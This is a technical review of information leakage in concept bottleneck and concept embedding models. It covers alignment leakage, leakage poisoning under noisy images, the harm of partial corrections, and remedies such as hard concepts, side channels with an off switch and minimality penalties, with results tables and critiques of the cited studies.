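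These results don't contradict those of Parisini and colleagues, because one concept's vector can determine another concept's value and still be far from that concept's vector. Each concept has its own layers for producing vectors, and the label predictor has separate weights for each. Apart from the shared scoring function, nothing in the design makes a position in one concept's space comparable with the same position in another's. The study by Parisini and colleagues is a good reason not to infer relations between concepts from the distances between their embeddings, but it is weak evidence about how much information the embeddings contain.

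### Properties that no concept names

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* handles the missing baseline differently. It trains one classifier to predict a property of the image that the concepts don't name from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's whole bottleneck. The table shows how much adding the bottleneck reduces uncertainty about the property, as a percentage of the property's entropy.

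| Images and type of unnamed property | No concepts | Standard model | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scenes, relevant to the label | 35.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| Synthetic scenes, relevant | 45.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), relevant | 19.8 | 18.5 | 27.2 |
| Birds, relevant | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Animals, relevant | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Laboratory scenes, irrelevant to the label | 11.3 | 7.4 | 15.5 |
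| Synthetic scenes, irrelevant | 42.7 | 20.6 | 40.9 |

On the laboratory scenes and the small photographs, the CEM kept more unnamed information than even a network trained without concepts. The paper's claim that CEMs generally keep the most overstates its results. On the synthetic scenes, the CEM kept slightly less information than the standard model about the properties that matter for the label.

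It did keep about twice as much information as the standard model about the scene's orientation, which doesn't matter for the label. So some of the extra content is probably there only because the vectors have room for it, rather than to make up for missing concepts.

The figures for birds and animals are close to zero for every model, including the one without concepts, so they don't show that CEMs are pure on these datasets. With species-level labels, the named concepts probably come close to identifying the species, which in turn determines the unnamed concepts. The bottleneck then has little uncertainty about the unnamed concepts to remove.

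### Alignment leakage

CEMs respond well to corrections, but Parisini and colleagues describe how this could happen even if the vectors don't represent their concepts.

Parisini and colleagues call a vector aligned if it matches the true state of its concept. For a bird with black wings, the vector for "present" is aligned and the vector for "absent" is unaligned, and the reverse holds for a bird without them. Correcting a concept to its true state always puts the aligned vector in place. RandInt makes the same correction during training, and when it does, the label loss directly adjusts only the aligned vector. Training can therefore reduce the label error by making aligned vectors more informative about the label than unaligned ones. They call this alignment leakage.

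Suppose a label predictor used the vector it received only for clues to the species, not for whether the wings were black. If aligned vectors contained better clues, correcting the concept would still make the label more accurate, because it would select the more informative of the model's two vectors. A wrong correction would select the less informative one. This would do little damage for one or two concepts, but the damage would add up over many. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this pattern when they entered wrong values.

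To measure the effect, let J be the share of the label's entropy that a set of vectors accounts for, averaged over concepts. The alignment leakage score is

J(aligned ĉ⁺) − J(unaligned ĉ⁺) + J(aligned ĉ⁻) − J(unaligned ĉ⁻)

The score lies between −2 and 2, and a positive value means aligned vectors are more informative about the label. It must include both ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻ because the aligned and unaligned versions of a vector come from different images. For instance, aligned ĉ⁺ vectors come only from birds with black wings, and there may be few such species to tell apart. The same imbalance affects the ĉ⁻ vectors in the opposite direction, so the two effects cancel if every vector identifies the species equally well. All four terms also involve vectors of the same length, which avoids comparing an embedding with a single number.

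Parisini and colleagues found scores significantly different from zero on the table-of-numbers task (TabularToy) and on the bird photographs (CUB). The scores were higher in models with a high λ and a high RandInt probability, as the explanation predicts. They found no alignment leakage on the flat shapes (dSprites), the 3D scenes (3dshapes) or the skin lesions (HAM10K).

A CEM can also respond well to corrections without alignment leakage. If both of a concept's vectors contain plenty of information about the label, replacing one with the other leaves most of that information in place. Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs with severe leakage could have an intervention score of zero, the same as a hard model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* similarly explains that corrections work in CEMs because they exchange one image-specific vector for another, which doesn't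 destroy the leaked information. A CEM's good response to corrections is therefore not evidence that its concepts are pure.

It is still unclear how much of the CEM's good response to corrections comes from alignment leakage. Parisini and colleagues suggest only that such mechanisms may help explain it, and they note that CEMs trained without RandInt respond only mildly to corrections. This is consistent with their explanation, but equally consistent with the original one, that RandInt trains each vector to represent its own state of the concept. An experiment could distinguish the two by removing the information about the concept's state from aligned vectors, giving those vectors to the label predictor, and checking whether corrections still helped.

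## Does unintended content do harm?

Leaked information usually makes a model's labels more accurate, at least on images like those in its training data. The objections are that it interferes with seeing why a model chose a label and with correcting the model when it is wrong, the two things people want concept scores for. Experiments show that leakage can spoil corrections, although suitable training prevents much of the damage. The user studies described earlier did not test whether leakage misleads people who read the scores, so this is still unknown.

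### Hidden information in a tumour grade

Parisini and colleagues argue against leakage using the hypothetical cancer model mentioned earlier, which recommends treatment from a biopsy. Information about whether the cancer has spread gets into the model's score for tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope.

In an invented example, two patients have high-grade tumours. The model scores "high grade" at 0.70 for the first patient, whose cancer has not spread, and at 0.95 for the second, whose cancer has spread. It recommends surgery alone when the score is below 0.85 and adds chemotherapy when the score is above 0.85. The model grades both tumours correctly and recommends the right treatment for each patient.

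A doctor reading these scores would think that the second patient needs chemotherapy because the tumour is more clearly high-grade. The actual reason is that the cancer has spread, which isn't in the explanation. Entering the true grade can also lead to the wrong treatment. If the doctor confirms the first patient's grade by setting the score to 1, the model adds chemotherapy that this patient doesn't need. If a new examination shows that the second patient's tumour is low-grade and the doctor enters 0, the model drops the chemotherapy, although the cancer has still spread.

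Parisini and colleagues conclude that a clinician could not meaningfully supervise or safely correct such a model. They did not build one, so the example shows what could happen but not how often it does. Their matched pairs, in which two equally accurate models responded very differently to an oracle, are stronger evidence that leakage can ruin corrections.

They also cite research in which leakage made it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker influence the label. But they regard some leakage as useful to the model, because information about other concepts can serve as a backup when the encoder gets a concept wrong.

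### Accuracy with few concepts

The benefit to accuracy is clearest when the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, in their 2025 study of unfamiliar images, trained models on all the bird and animal concepts, then on a random quarter of the bird concepts and a random tenth of the animal concepts. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on ordinary test images.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth |
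|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Standard, soft | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

Leakage helps accuracy on familiar images. When most concepts were missing, the standard model lost more than ten percentage points on both tasks, while the CEM lost about two points on birds and one on animals.

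### Corrections to unfamiliar images

The same study found that this extra information becomes a problem when test images differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels very light or very dark. A person can often still recognise the concepts in such an image, so correcting the model's concepts should fix the prediction. After every concept was corrected, standard models were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but CEMs were still much less accurate on the noisy images.

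This is because correcting a concept sets it to a fixed 0 or 1 in a standard soft model, but to an image-specific vector in a CEM. Once a person has corrected every concept, the standard model's label predictor receives nothing computed from the noisy image, while the CEM's still receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. When they plotted the CEM's embeddings for clean and noisy bird images, the two groups remained separate even after every concept was set to its true value.

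A standard concept bottleneck model trained jointly can also leak information, but correcting all its concepts erases what leaked. This protects the model from noise but also removes information it may need when concepts are missing. In a CEM, the leaked information remains after correction, which helps on familiar images but hurts on unfamiliar ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for a model's accuracy after a person has corrected some of its concepts. The model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that sees only the corrected values and no image. If it is less accurate, the information it uses from the image hurts accuracy more than it helps. They estimated the ideal classifier's accuracy with a small neural network.

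Besides the uncertainty-based scaling described earlier, their remedy, MixCEM, randomly drops image-specific parts of its vectors during training so that the label predictor learns to work without them. On noisy images, MixCEM met the minimum standard except on CIFAR-10 and over a short stretch on CelebA. Its largest advantage after corrections was on the animal task with only a tenth of the concepts, about 48% over the CEM and 41% over IntCEM. It also did better on blurred images, low-resolution images, and coloured digits after training on plain ones.

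MixCEM made much less difference before any corrections. On the bird dataset with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced the CEM's accuracy from 74.4% to 24.1% and MixCEM's from 74.5% to 29.7%. MixCEM avoided only about a tenth of the CEM's loss, so most of the loss probably has other causes, such as the image network failing on noisy pixels. Corrections to MixCEM also don't always restore the accuracy it has on clean images, and they require a person who can still recognise the concept.

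### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga also led the studies that introduced CEMs and first described leakage poisoning, one of the harms of leakage.

The argument starts from the claim that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. A designer with an incomplete set must either allow some leakage or accept less accurate predictions, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people valued accuracy over interpretability.

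The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. In both, the representation of concept i consists of a part c̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual rᵢ, which it does not change. The symbol r stands for all the residuals together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i.

Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means the residuals contain all the information the image contains about the label beyond the true concepts. Localisation means the part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

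To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-correction term to the training loss. This term is the label error that remains when every concept is set to its true value. Minimising it provably produces sufficiency under idealised assumptions, but there is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues instead that neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and that it is simpler for the label predictor to use a concept from the input that the correction changes than for the encoder to store a second copy elsewhere.

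The main experiments used the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. CEMs and hybrid models with a small side channel responded to corrections about as well as, or better than, an independently trained model with very little leakage. Jointly trained logit models, hybrids with a large side channel and CEMs without RandInt hardly responded or got worse. All three responded well after training with the full-correction term. These results refute the claim that leakage necessarily makes corrections useless.

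The term even worked on a network with no concept loss. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of the network's units with true concept values and penalized the remaining label errors. Correcting those units then improved the network's label predictions, and the units' own values predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

In one exception, on animals with 9 of their 85 concepts, jointly trained soft models with the full-correction term were initially more accurate than independent models but lost accuracy as an oracle corrected their concepts. In these models, each correction overwrites a score that also carries leaked information. The full-correction term works best in designs that keep this information after a correction.

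To test whether leakage makes a model less interpretable, the paper then compares an independent model with a hybrid that has 500 unlabelled units and was trained with the full-correction term. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the species and the independent model 47.6%, but their average concept AUC was nearly the same (0.937 and 0.939).

Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models from different training runs shared 4.45, while a hybrid without the full-correction term shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures show no sign of lost interpretability, and calls the critics' charge "unfalsifiable" because they have not specified which definition of interpretability leakage violates. Espinosa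 Zarlenga also argues that a leaky model still gives a partial explanation, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and make many more mistakes.

### Weaknesses in the defence

The gap between 47.6% and 73.3% overstates how much these models need leakage. The true values of 22 bird concepts (though perhaps a different 22) were enough for 84% accuracy, so the independent model's errors probably come more from wrong concept predictions than from missing concepts. Better concept predictions could close much of the gap without leakage, although an encoder can't reliably predict features that are out of view. The case that leakage is necessary is stronger for CelebA, where even the true concepts don't determine the class.

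The measures of interpretability also miss the hybrid's unlabelled units, the part that matters most. Concept AUC evaluates the 22 labelled units and ignores the other 500. The comparison of weights includes all the units, but a unit's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight, and many small contributions can outweigh a large one. For example, a concept score that ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 2 for some species can change that species' total by at most 2. A hundred unlabelled units that vary by 1, each with a weight of 0.1, can together change it by 10, yet none of them would appear among the top five.

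Loose claims that leakage makes models "uninterpretable" can fairly be called unfalsifiable. That criticism is less fair to Parisini and colleagues, who call a model interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to the values of meaningful concepts. One can test this by changing an image while keeping its concept scores the same and checking whether the predicted label changes. Saralajew and colleagues came close to this test by blurring body parts in bird photographs. The CEM's predicted species changed in about a fifth of cases while the relevant concept's score hardly changed.

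Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept set, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either. This confuses the prediction with the true label. A hard model trained independently computes its label from the displayed concept values, however few, so the user can see which values produced a prediction even when it is wrong. A leaky model's predictions are better but less completely explained, and which is preferable depends on the task. For example, if a designer wants to find out that an important concept is missing, low accuracy is a useful warning that leakage would hide.

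Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit shortcuts, such as a background that happens to match the label, but sets the problem aside because all neural networks share it. But people choose a concept bottleneck partly because its list of concepts should expose shortcuts, and leakage lets the model use shortcuts that the list doesn't show.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

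The full-correction term trains a model for when a person corrects every concept. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues examined what happens when a person has corrected only some of them. Verghese's co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a senior author of the study by Parisini and colleagues, so the work brings together both sides of the dispute.

They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the average label error after the correction minus the average error before it:

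η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

Here R is the average label error on test images and ∅ means no corrections. A positive η means true concept values made the predictions worse. This is called partial harm if S leaves out some labelled concepts and endpoint harm if S includes them all.

Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly does. To put their construction in terms of the cancer example, let c be 1 for a high-grade tumour, let u be 1 if the cancer has spread, and let the intensity of treatment a patient needs be y = c + 3u. The model has a concept score for grade and a side channel that records whether u differs from the predicted grade. The label predictor works out u from the concept score and the side channel together.

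Take a patient with a high-grade tumour that has not spread, who needs an intensity of 1. The encoder wrongly predicts a low grade:

| | Grade used | Side channel | Inferred spread | Predicted intensity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 (same) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 (same) | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Correcting the grade leaves the side channel unchanged. "Same" now refers to a high grade, so the label predictor predicts that the cancer has spread. If the encoder gets the grade wrong for 10% of patients, correcting the grade raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

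The proof shows that the two conditions don't guarantee benign leakage, but it is weaker evidence about the models that training produces. In the construction, the correction makes the errors larger but doesn't change the share of patients with a wrong prediction. The errors can grow without limit only because y can be arbitrarily large. The full-correction term would also discourage this arrangement, since a side channel that recorded spread directly would leave no error after the correction.

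Experiments with trained hybrid models are therefore more informative. In synthetic tasks with five labelled concepts and up to 15 hidden ones, Verghese and colleagues tried making the corrections in every possible order. Without extra training terms, 84% of the orders included a harmful step on the way. The full-correction term removed the harm that remained after all the corrections, but making only some of them still did some harm.

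They therefore added a second term, which penalizes each correction that increases the label error. For one more correction, the penalty is

max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

The largest partial harm fell by up to 99.7% with both terms. Harmful orders were more common when the label depended more on hidden concepts, but the largest partial harm did not increase.

For birds, they trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tested 512 random orders of correction. The full-correction term reduced the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting every concept no longer raised the error on average. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the second term lowered this to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

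The 91.2% makes the harm seem worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues counted any increase in error above 0.00000001 as harm. They measured error by log loss, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054. This is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value, for example from 0.780 to 0.776. But these are averages over all the test photographs, so corrections may have made predictions much worse for some photographs and better for others.

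Corrections did almost no harm in these models, but supplying true values for all 50 concepts improved the log loss by only 0.0019. One likely reason is that the side channel already contained most of what the model needed to identify the species. Another is that Verghese and colleagues used crowdworkers' noisy labels for each photograph, while Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiments used species-level labels, which make each correction a reliable clue to the species.

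The full-correction term also raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156. Adding the second term lowered it only to 0.146.

Verghese and colleagues propose judging leakage by every sequence of corrections a person might make. This is a better test than sufficiency and localisation because it measures the harm directly. But it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from leakage, because their experiments included only hybrid models and no model without leakage. They point out that partial corrections can do harm even with a complete concept set. A person who corrects "black crown" but leaves a wrong value for "black throat" may create a combination that the label predictor was never trained on. Whether the same training would protect CEMs is also untested.

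### What users correct and what they understand

In practice, people correct only some of the concepts. In the study by Bogani and colleagues, participants who could change concepts made an average of about seven changes across ten emails and ten across ten sparrows, with six concepts shown each time. In the skin study by Furby and colleagues, doctors who edited an image's concepts changed an average of 2.5 of the 22. A model's behaviour after one to three corrections therefore matters more to users than its behaviour after all the concepts are corrected.

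Neither study shows whether leakage misleads people. Bogani and colleagues trained their concept encoder and label predictor independently, which leaves little opportunity for leakage, and they did not compare models with different amounts of it. They found that concepts can help people reject a wrong label, but this may not hold for a leaky model, because the concepts it displays may not be the reason for its label.

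Furby and colleagues did not measure leakage either. Leakage could explain why the doctors' edits failed to improve the model's diagnoses. So could a difference in how the model and the doctors weighted the concepts, which is the explanation Furby and colleagues prefer.

Furby and colleagues also looked for signs of misplaced trust. When doctors left an image's concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time, although the model was right on only 70% of the images in the study. When they changed concepts, they agreed with its initial diagnosis 66% of the time. The researchers infer that making changes helps people judge how far to trust the model. But doctors who already doubt a diagnosis have more reason to change its concepts, so they may have agreed less even before making any changes.

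A direct test would be to give people two equally accurate models, one leaky and one not, and ask them to predict how the label will change when they change a concept. The matched pairs from Parisini and colleagues show that such models exist. If people predicted the leaky model's behaviour just as well as the other's, the claim that leakage undermines understanding would be much weaker.

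## Can unintended content be removed, and at what cost?

How much accuracy a model loses when unintended content is removed depends mostly on the concept set. If the true concepts determine the label, the model can in principle predict it without leaked information. If they don't, most remedies either accept lower accuracy or move the extra information to a part of the model that is clearly separate from the named concepts.

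### Hard concepts and independent training

The simplest remedy is to train the label predictor on the true concepts, then convert the encoder's scores to zeros and ones before passing them to it. The conversion removes the difference between scores of 0.71 and 0.93, and training on the true concepts, called independent training, keeps the label predictor from learning to rely on the encoder's mistakes.

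*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurate hard models are with complete and incomplete concept sets. The last row of the table is for a linear classifier that receives the true concepts.

| Label accuracy (%) | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
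| Hard model | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| True concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

Hard concepts barely lower performance when the concept set is complete, but when it is incomplete, they lower it by 17 points on birds and 24 on animals. Better concept predictions could recover much of the loss on birds, but on animals the model would still be 16 points behind the network without concepts.

Thresholding also discards the encoder's confidence. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep this information with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with random units of the encoder switched off. They threshold each prediction and pass the average to the label predictor, so if seven out of ten predictions are "present", it receives 0.7.

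On the digits without 3s and 4s, this method was 50.2% accurate, about the same as guessing, so the leak was gone. On a synthetic task in which the concept is ambiguous for one label and clear for the other, it was 95.2% accurate, compared with 51.9% for plain thresholding. Lockhart and colleagues count this gain as useful uncertainty. But the true concept appears not to help predict the label in that task, so under the usual definition the gain is also leakage.

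### Letting hard concepts depend on each other

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives two reasons why hard models are less accurate than soft ones. Concepts may be missing, and the encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose an encoder can't tell whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5. If it draws the two values independently, a quarter of the draws will have both fur and scales, and a quarter will have neither.

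Their encoder is autoregressive, which means that it predicts the concepts one after another, using the image and the values it has already drawn:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Once the model has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. It draws 200 complete lists of concepts, predicts the label from each and averages the predictions.

Corrections need an extra step, because a concept drawn early isn't affected by the correction of a later one. Suppose the model draws a value for fur before scales, and a user sets scales to "present". For each list of concepts, the model draws fur as usual, sets scales to "present", and weights the list by the probability it would have given that value at that point. Lists with fur get a weight near zero, so correcting scales also removes fur.

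Havasi and colleagues tested the design on bird images and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital label is a warning score from 0 to 15, and the 22 concepts describe vital signs, such as "severe fever". The table's concept columns give the share of cases in which the model predicted every concept correctly.

| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
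|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard, separate concepts | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model was almost as accurate as the best soft model on birds and slightly more accurate on the hospital data. After corrections, it was the most accurate model on both datasets, while the jointly trained soft models got worse.

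Shorter training is a more likely cause of the soft models' low concept accuracy on birds than leakage, which Havasi and colleagues blame. They trained the soft models for 60 passes through the bird images and the hard model for 150. In their table, the independent soft model, whose encoder is not trained on label errors, was no better than the joint one. The hard models' label predictor also had a hidden layer, while the soft models' was linear.

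The autoregressive model got all 112 bird concepts right about as often as it got the species right (81.4% and 81.7%). Because the concepts were labeled by species, the encoder may in effect have identified the species, so its high concept accuracy doesn't show that it detected each concept in the image.

Training the autoregressive model took about twice as long as training a plain hard model on the bird data, and six times as long on the hospital data. The autoregressive design also doesn't help with missing concepts. In tests with incomplete concept sets, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a label accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 68.9% for the autoregressive model and 73.8% for a standard one. On laboratory scenes, the autoregressive model reached 24.2% and the standard one 99.9%.

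### A side channel with an off switch

To make up for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, z, of unnamed yes-or-no units, with 20 units for the hospital data and 100 for the bird data. The label predictor receives z along with the named concepts, and it trains on the true concept values, as it does under Espinosa Zarlenga's full-correction term.

This may be why the side channel did not spoil corrections, although it had in the hybrid models of 2022. Models with a side channel and only some of the concepts responded to corrections about as well as a hard model with all of them, except on birds when only one or two groups of concepts were involved.

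With the side channel on, the named concepts explain only part of each prediction. A designer can inspect the unnamed units and may recognise a missing concept in one of them, but the units may not mean anything to a person. Havasi and colleagues therefore make it possible to switch the channel off. They train a small network to predict z from the named concepts, and the model can use this predicted value in place of the real z. The label then depends on the named concepts alone, and accuracy returns to that of a hard model without a side channel.

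Comparing the two modes shows how much the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues express this as a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the information the concepts provide about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the input provide together. For example, in one task the label is 1 if at least two of three independent concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time. The label has an entropy of 1 bit. Two of the concepts determine the label half the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so they provide 0.5 bits. If the input determines the label, C for those two concepts is 0.5.

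Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a measure that is easier to interpret, the sidechannel independence score (SIS). They run the model once normally and once with side-channel values that don't depend on the image. SIS is the share of images that get the same label both times. They also apply it to concept embedding models (CEMs), treating the image-specific vectors as the side channel.

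In a task with two equally common labels, a score of 50% can mean complete dependence on the side channel, because unrelated predictions agree about half the time. Debot and Marra also understate the margin of error in their example. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, they report a margin of two points in each direction, but their formula gives about four.

Several designs were trained on celebrity faces and on sums of two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both tasks. They used the side channel even on the digits, where the concepts determine the answer and some of the label predictors were flexible enough to compute it from the concepts alone.

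Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the predictions of the two runs. A designer can adjust the penalty's weight to trade accuracy for independence from the side channel. The loss of accuracy was sometimes small. A linear model that predicts whether a celebrity looks young was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, its largest weights were on concepts such as "gray hair" instead of unnamed units. The penalty also made corrections more effective.

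On the digit sums, models with linear label predictors were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. The concepts determine the sum, so the side channel wasn't supplying missing information. Debot and Marra attribute the dependence to the predictors being too simple to work out the sum from the concepts alone, so they use the side channel to compensate. A more flexible label predictor avoids this tradeoff between accuracy and independence, but its calculation is harder for a person to follow.

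Debot and Marra assume that some other measure keeps the concept scores free of leakage. A standard joint model has no side channel, so its SIS would be 100% however much its concept scores leaked. If training adjusts the concept scores to reduce label errors, penalizing the side channel could push information into those scores.

### Sufficient but not minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss makes each score sufficient for predicting its concept, but nothing in the objective makes the score minimal, that is, free of other information.

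The paper's minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty on

I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ)

This is the information that the score for concept j contains about the image beyond the concept's true value. It is zero if all images with black wings get scores from the same distribution, whatever else they show. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for real images, so the paper derives a simple stand-in.

The model adds random noise to each score, so that each image has a distribution of possible scores, p(ĉⱼ | x). The penalty can then be written as a comparison between this distribution and the one for all images with the same concept value:

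I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ) = average of D( p(ĉⱼ | x) ‖ p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

The distribution p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) is unknown, because it depends on every image that shares the concept value. The paper replaces it with a distribution q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) that the designer chooses. This changes the average by a known amount:

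average of D( p(ĉⱼ | x) ‖ q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) ) = I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ) + average of D( p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) ‖ q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) )

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is at least as large as the unwanted information. Training that makes the left side small therefore makes the unwanted information small.

The designer chooses normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The one for the image is centred on the encoder's output gⱼ(x), and q is centred on a fixed target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. For two such distributions, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres:

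D = ½ (gⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

The whole penalty thus comes down to pulling each score towards one of two fixed values. Leaving out constant factors, training minimises

L_Y + λ L_C + γ Σⱼ (gⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A correction inserts the target itself, so nobody has to choose a percentile.

The noise matters as much as the targets. If two black-winged species had average scores of 2.9 and 3.1, a label predictor could always tell them apart without noise, but with noise, a guess based on this score would be right only 54% of the time. However, the penalty applies to each concept separately, so small differences can add up across concepts. If all 112 scores differed by 0.2 in this way, a label predictor that combined them would be right about 85% of the time.

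The penalty also can't reach zero unless the image shows whether the concept is present. If a bird's wings are out of view, the encoder's best output for a wing concept lies between −3 and 3, and that intermediate score gives the label predictor information about the photograph.

### What the penalty removed

The paper tested three penalty strengths on incomplete concept sets. In the table below, "extra information" is the percentage of uncertainty about unnamed, label-relevant properties that the scores remove and the true concepts do not.

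| Images | Extra information: none / light / heavy penalty | Label accuracy (%): none / light / heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scenes | 28.1 / 10.7 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 92.7 / 24.9 |
| Synthetic scenes | 18.1 / 2.5 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 18.0 / 17.6 | 73.8 / 72.4 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 77.6 / 78.3 / 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 / 1.0 / 0.7 | 91.1 / 90.6 / 88.7 |

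Even a light penalty removed all measurable information about properties that don't matter for the label, such as the orientation of a scene. Concept accuracy hardly changed; on birds, a heavy penalty lowered it from 96.3% to 95.8%.

On the synthetic scenes, the test overstates how much unintended content a light penalty removes. The label is the shape of an object, and the test measures only information about the unnamed properties, which are the colours of the floor and wall. With the light penalty, the scores held almost no information about these colours, yet the model still identified every shape. The named concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, so the scores must also have carried information about the shape itself. The heavy penalty removed this information too, and the model lost its high accuracy.

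On CIFAR-10, even a heavy penalty removed hardly any of the extra information. The paper suggests that the image network may limit the penalty's effect on varied photographs. Concept accuracy was only about 85%, which fits this explanation, since an encoder can't match its scores to the targets when its predictions are uncertain.

Corrections worked best with a light or medium penalty, especially when only some of the concepts were corrected. The minimal model then outperformed the autoregressive model on CIFAR-10 and birds. On animals, where every model had little extra information, they all responded to corrections about equally well.

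### Penalizing all information about the image

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalizes I(ĉ; x), which is all the information that the scores hold about the image. This quantity has two parts:

I(ĉ; x) = I(ĉ; c) + I(ĉ; x | c)

Here I(ĉ; c) measures the intended content, and I(ĉ; x | c) measures everything else ĉ encodes about x. The penalty applies to both, and only the concept loss preserves the intended content. The objective also rewards information about the label, whether or not it comes from the named concepts. The penalty is therefore likely to remove irrelevant detail more readily than leaked information about the label.

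Unlike the minimal model, this method usually made label predictions more accurate. On the bird dataset, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% for a jointly trained soft model and from 75.9% to 77.8% for IntCEM, the intervention-aware version of the CEM. On aPY, a set of photographs of objects and animals, the soft model gained five to six points. Results on the animal dataset hardly changed.

The oracle impurity score, which measures information about other concepts, fell from 4.7% to 2.0% for the soft bird model and from 8.7% to about 6.1% for IntCEM. For an independently trained hard model, the change was within the variation between runs. The paper did not measure leakage about the label separately. Corrections raised accuracy steadily in the penalized models, while the ordinary soft joint model lost accuracy partway through.

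It is unclear whether the penalty caused these improvements in the way the paper proposes. The penalty is supposed to reduce how much information about the image the scores contain, but the paper's estimates were lower for ordinary concept bottleneck models than for the penalized versions. The paper's explanation is that ordinary models compress too much and lose useful content. Tests of six penalty strengths were also inconclusive, so some other change in the training procedure may be responsible for the gains.

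### Encoders that rebuild the image

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) changes the encoder to a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the whole code. Part of the code represents the named concepts and the rest represents unnamed factors, such as the background. The label predictor receives only the concepts, so the unnamed factors can hold other content without creating a side channel.

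The aim is alignment, which is stricter than disentanglement. Each concept score must depend on only one underlying factor, and it must also rise or fall steadily with that factor. A size score that jumped up and down as an object grew could be perfectly disentangled, but a person couldn't use it to judge the object's size.

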